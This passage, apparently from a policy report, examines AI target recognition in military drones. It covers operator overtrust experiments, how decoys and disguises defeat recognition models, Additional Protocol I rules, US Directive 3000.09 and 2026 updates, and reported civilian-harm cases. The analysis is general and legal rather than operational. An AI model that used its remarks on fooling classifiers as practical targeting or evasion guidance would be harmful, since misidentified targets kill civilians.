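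Holbrook and colleagues tested a task closer to a targeting decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They showed volunteers a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then showed one of the pictures again without its mark. The volunteers said which it was, heard a robot agree or disagree, and made a final choice. The robot's responses were random. When it disagreed, the volunteers changed their identification in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in another. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to 50%.

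Neither experiment used trained drone operators, and the second made the task so hard that people had reason to doubt themselves. A little knowledge of AI may not help. In a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked people to identify aircraft with or without advice. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice slightly, while those with a little more relied on it too heavily. This over-reliance levelled off among the most experienced.

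Agreeing with a good model is usually right, so the overall rate of agreement doesn't show whether the operator catches its mistakes. The useful figure is the share of wrong proposals that the operator approves. If a model wrongly proposes 3% of civilian vehicles as targets and the operator approves 10% of those proposals, the drone attacks 0.3% of the civilian vehicles it passes. If he approves 65%, as the students did, it attacks about 2%. An evaluator can measure this by mixing wrong proposals into training flights without warning the operators. The same operators should also judge some clips without the model's boxes, to show whether their wrong answers come from deference to the model or from a picture too poor to read.

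Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations raised the same concern before UN talks in November 2026. Rabechault and Zamora report in *'A moral red line'?* that she asked what supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement instead of giving a "rubber stamp" to the machine.

### When confirmation catches a disguise or a decoy

An operator can correct a false alarm only if he can see what is wrong with it. He will probably reject a flat painting of an aircraft once the drone has moved far enough to show that it has no height. He may also reject a plywood launcher if the drone circles it for a minute, but probably not if he gets 9 seconds of blurred video. He will usually accept an inflatable tank good enough to deceive people, and the model's label may make him more confident that it is real.

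Having an operator confirm the model's detections does not help with targets the model misses. An operator who looks only at the boxes the software draws will not notice a striped truck that the model failed to detect.

A person confirming the model's identification from the video cannot recognise a military truck painted in a haulier's colours, because only information from outside the image can identify it. A second person who has that information adds more protection than one who looks at the same video.

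### What the law asks of an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, binds both Russia and Ukraine. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts some of the treaty's rules as customary law. Article 48, the basic rule of distinction, allows attacks only on military objectives.

Article 52 of Additional Protocol I defines military objectives more narrowly than a catalogue of enemy equipment does. An object counts only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A working tank normally qualifies by its nature. A truck may qualify only through its use, which its shape doesn't reveal. Destroying a burned-out tank usually offers no advantage, but a model that labels it "tank" would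 still be scored as correct on its test set.

Article 52 of Additional Protocol I presumes, in case of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not serving the military. Its examples are places of worship, homes and schools, but an ordinary lorry on a public road plausibly falls under the same rule. Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The Protocol sets no percentage at which doubt ends. A confidence score of 90% cannot settle whether doubt remains, especially on a road where most of the traffic is civilian.

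Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and they must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive or that the target is not military. A model can correctly identify an army truck and still fail to report the crowded bus beside it, because identifying a target is a different task from estimating who else would be hurt.

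Once a drone without a link is in the air, its commander can no longer cancel the attack, so he has to take more of the precautions before launch, such as choosing a stretch of road without civilian traffic and limiting the search to 20 minutes. The software can add a check for people or civilian vehicles nearby, but this check also relies on a catalogue.

### Reviewing the weapon

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Trial results for each condition help with this decision, because a drone that is lawful on an empty military road may be unlawful on one that civilians also use. The article doesn't prescribe a method, oblige the state to publish the result, or specify whether a retrained model counts as a new weapon. A cautious reviewer would repeat the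 review whenever an update adds a class, removes a human check or changes which objects the weapon attacks.

American policy is more specific about testing. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires that weapons function as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who use practicable countermeasures. A weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or request further input from an operator. The directive applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

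The 2012 version of this policy, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, already listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. It also prohibited an armed drone designed to attack only targets chosen by an operator from choosing new ones when it lost its link.

The directive sets no pass mark, so two offices could test the same drone and disagree about whether it is good enough. It binds the US military but not Ukraine, even when Ukraine uses American drones. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

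### Changes up to December 2026

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews, according to *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security described the update as still pending in July, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December, three months after the 3 September deadline. Until one does, the 2023 version is the published standard. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement.

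The Pentagon had already revised its targeting guidance in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says the Pentagon now expects systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. According to the guidance, future warfare may also require completely autonomous systems. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg* reports that the guidance warns against relying too much on AI output without human control. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing present practice, which doesn't contradict the guidance on future systems.

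Legal reviews are also getting faster, at least for weapons that shoot down drones. A memo of 28 September sets a target of 10 days from when reviewers receive the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That is enough time to reuse existing test results, but it leaves little for new trials in snow or against a new decoy.

States have not amended the articles of Additional Protocol I discussed here. In November 2026, the parties to a separate treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties left open whether the instrument will be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most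 states wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one.

### Civilian harm attributed to target selection

There are few public cases in which an onboard model may have chosen a target and civilians were hurt. One is the attack by seven Russian V2U drones in May 2025, though an operator may still have been involved. The summary of the CSIS report refers to civilian casualties from the drone's use, but the account of this attack gives no location or casualty count. The case is reasonable evidence that V2Us attacked near civilians, but weak evidence that software chose the target.

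The evidence is better for a strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* relays a New York Times investigation which found that Russian operators directed the drone to the station and its software then picked a target there, believed to be propane tanks. Investigators found a Jetson Orin computer in the wreckage, along with software that appeared to select targets by sight. These finds make it likely that the drone could choose a target, but it is harder to prove from wreckage that it did so on this flight.

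The software may have determined which object exploded, but people had chosen to send a weapon to a petrol station, and that decision put the civilians at risk. An operator aiming by hand might have hit the same tanks.

A much deadlier strike, on 28 February 2026, involved a different failure. An American Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. Sources briefed on preliminary findings blamed outdated intelligence that still described the site as part of a naval base. Former military officials blamed people and stale data rather than AI. In a passage on the Iran war, Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* reports that Pentagon investigators also identified excessive reliance on Maven. None of this points to an onboard recognition model. A weapon that goes exactly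 where its operators send it will still hit a school if they choose the target from outdated intelligence.

### Who decides in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone makers generally say that they leave the decision to strike with a person. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that the final attack always follows an operator's command, to protect civilians. Every other Ukrainian drone company the reporter spoke to said the same. Another reason, Matviyuk said, is that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, drones with AI regularly missed targets that pilots could see.

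These statements agree with what Ukrainian officials say, but both groups have an interest in reassuring foreign partners. There is also at least one reported exception. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a test near Bakhmut in which ten drones killed at least two soldiers. This appears to be the test that Small Wars Journal reported near Chasiv Yar. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI had identified the targets and that "everything will be dead" in the selected area. If his description is accurate, the main protection for civilians was the choice of an area where there were none.

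Accounts also conflict on whether fully autonomous weapons exist. More than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts told Euromaidan Press that none exists yet. *Defining Autonomy* says both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If people send a drone to a petrol station and it then picks a tank as its target, the drone is autonomous under Directive 3000.09 as long as no operator selected that tank or a specific group of targets, even though people planned most of its flight.

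### The case for relying on the model

Supporters compare the model with the weapons an army would use without it. An unguided artillery shell fired at long range can land a hundred metres or more from its aim point, and it cannot be diverted if a bus drives into its path. A drone that recognises vehicles can hit one truck without destroying the houses beside the road. This argument is good if the army would otherwise shell the road. If the army would otherwise not attack, because the truck is too far away or too close to civilians, the drone adds to the danger. No public study appears to have compared how many civilians each method harms per military target destroyed.

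The other main argument is that a drone that can finish its attack after jamming cuts its link is less likely to miss and hit something else. Operators can also launch it from further away, which makes them safer. But for much of this benefit, the drone only needs to keep tracking a target that a person has already chosen. Letting it find a new target after losing the link is a much larger step and needs separate evidence.

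*Defining Autonomy* argues that waiting has a downside too, since Russia learns from every drone it sends. It recommends that American forces gain experience in training and exercises, where they control the environment. Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting could be useful in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. An evaluator could limit the model's operating envelope to such targets, but they would fall outside it as soon as the enemy covered them with nets.

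### The case against

Critics answer that drones carrying the same model all make the same mistakes. If 100 pilots each encountered a certain type of delivery van and had a 5% chance of mistaking it for an army truck, about five would attack. If 100 drones carried a model that had learned to make this mistake, nearly all could attack such vans before anyone found out. The model's average error rate over all vehicles might be the same as the pilots', but the harm would be concentrated on people who drive that type of van.

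Supporters can point out that one correction also fixes every copy once it reaches the drones, whereas 100 pilots need training one by one. Until the correction arrives, the army has to be able to ground the whole fleet within hours, so somebody must be looking for mistakes. If the drones attack without a communications link, the army may first learn of an error from the people they hit.

Anews reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people would apply to a drone that could select a target by itself using the infantry class in a catalogue such as ZIR's, but not to a model that only highlights soldiers on an operator's screen.

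The critics' other main objection is that testers cannot sample what an enemy has not yet invented. A force can reduce this risk by limiting each mission to a small area and a short time, and by letting the envelope expire after a few weeks. It can't remove the risk, because the enemy chooses when to change his trucks. If he repaints them the day after the trial, the drones will be searching for trucks that look different from those in the 300 clean passes.
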